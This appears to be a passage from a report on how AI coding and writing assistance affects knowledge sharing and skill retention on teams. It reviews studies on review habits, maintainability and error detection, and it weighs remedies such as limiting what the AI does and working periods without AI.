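*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* notes that code review teaches people about a system as well as catching defects. An engineer who approves a change without reading it learns nothing about the system, even if the change has no defects. Skipping review can therefore save time now but leave fewer people able to review later changes.

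Developers' accounts suggest they share less knowledge when they use AI. In a survey described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they talked problems through with colleagues less, reviewed fewer pull requests and got less feedback on their code. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. This leaves senior engineers more time for questions that AI answers badly, but they may take longer to notice that a junior is lost if they never hear the simple questions. The study did not measure how many people on a team could explain a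 given piece of code.

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), programmers worked on a Java web application with or without AI, and other programmers then made further changes to the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the experiment found no maintainability penalty for code written with AI. This is good evidence that AI-assisted code is not always too messy for the next person to work with.

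The study is weaker evidence about shared understanding, because the people who made the later changes were new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. In a company, the original author or a colleague who reviewed the code often makes the next change, and their advantage over a stranger is what a team may lose. Some AI users in the study were also very engaged. Two said they used AI only to get to know the technology and then wrote all the new code by hand. Agents that write whole features might give a different result.

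### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill matters only if somebody will need it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect that remembering syntax will matter less as AI improves. If the AI is always available and almost always right, a company may have little reason to pay people to stay good at work they no longer do.

Many people seem happy with that trade. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent for new tasks. Some saw no point in learning to build something the AI could build for them.

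AI can also teach, and the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured came from off-the-shelf tools without special safeguards. An engineer who joins a team could ask an AI how the payment system works at any hour, instead of waiting for one of the few people who know it. If the answers are reliable, understanding may become easier to rebuild when someone needs it, so a company would lose less by letting it lapse.

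The case for letting skills fade is strongest for skills that reviewers don't use. Someone who checks reports can safely forget how to format a chart, but she still needs to be able to tell whether a revenue figure includes a one-off sale, unless another check would catch the mistake. Shen and Tamkin saw the largest gap in people's ability to find errors, so the skills that people lose first may be ones they still need.

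An explanation from the AI doesn't fully solve this problem because it can repeat the original misunderstanding, as can the AI's tests and reviews of its own code. The engineer would then need some independent knowledge to notice the mistake.

### Which practices keep skill alive

Limiting what the AI will do has the best evidence, which comes from two experiments with learners, one with the guarded tutor and one with the chatbot that made students write their own code. The drawback, seen in the second experiment, is that students who wrote their own code lost much of the speed an agent would have given them.

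There is less evidence that attempting a task before consulting the AI preserves skill. The experiments with essay writers and doctors who did this measured the quality of their work on that task but did not test whether they were more skilled a month later.

The evidence conflicts on whether asking an AI for explanations helps people understand the code. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who asked for explanations tended to score high. But in the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code understood it no better than those who copied the task instructions into the prompt (64% and 65%). Students who told the agent in technical terms what code to write did best, at 74%. Participants in both studies chose whether to ask for explanations, so these differences may reflect who chose to ask.

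Shen and Tamkin found that people who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same on the quiz, so retyping didn't seem to help.

Regular periods without AI are an obvious remedy, but none of the colonoscopy studies tested whether they work. Doctors in the Polish study and in the study by Okumura and colleagues switched between working with and without AI, but the two studies had different results, and neither compared these doctors with doctors who always had AI. Periods without AI may also be hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

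A company could test whether unaided work preserves its own reviewers' skill by asking a random half of them to write one report in ten without AI, then giving everyone the same drafts with planted errors every few months. In the example at the start of this section, the practice adds 7.2 minutes to the average report. It would be worth the extra time in a given year only if the reviewers without practice had become at least 17% slower at checking and repairing, or if they missed enough additional errors to make up the difference.
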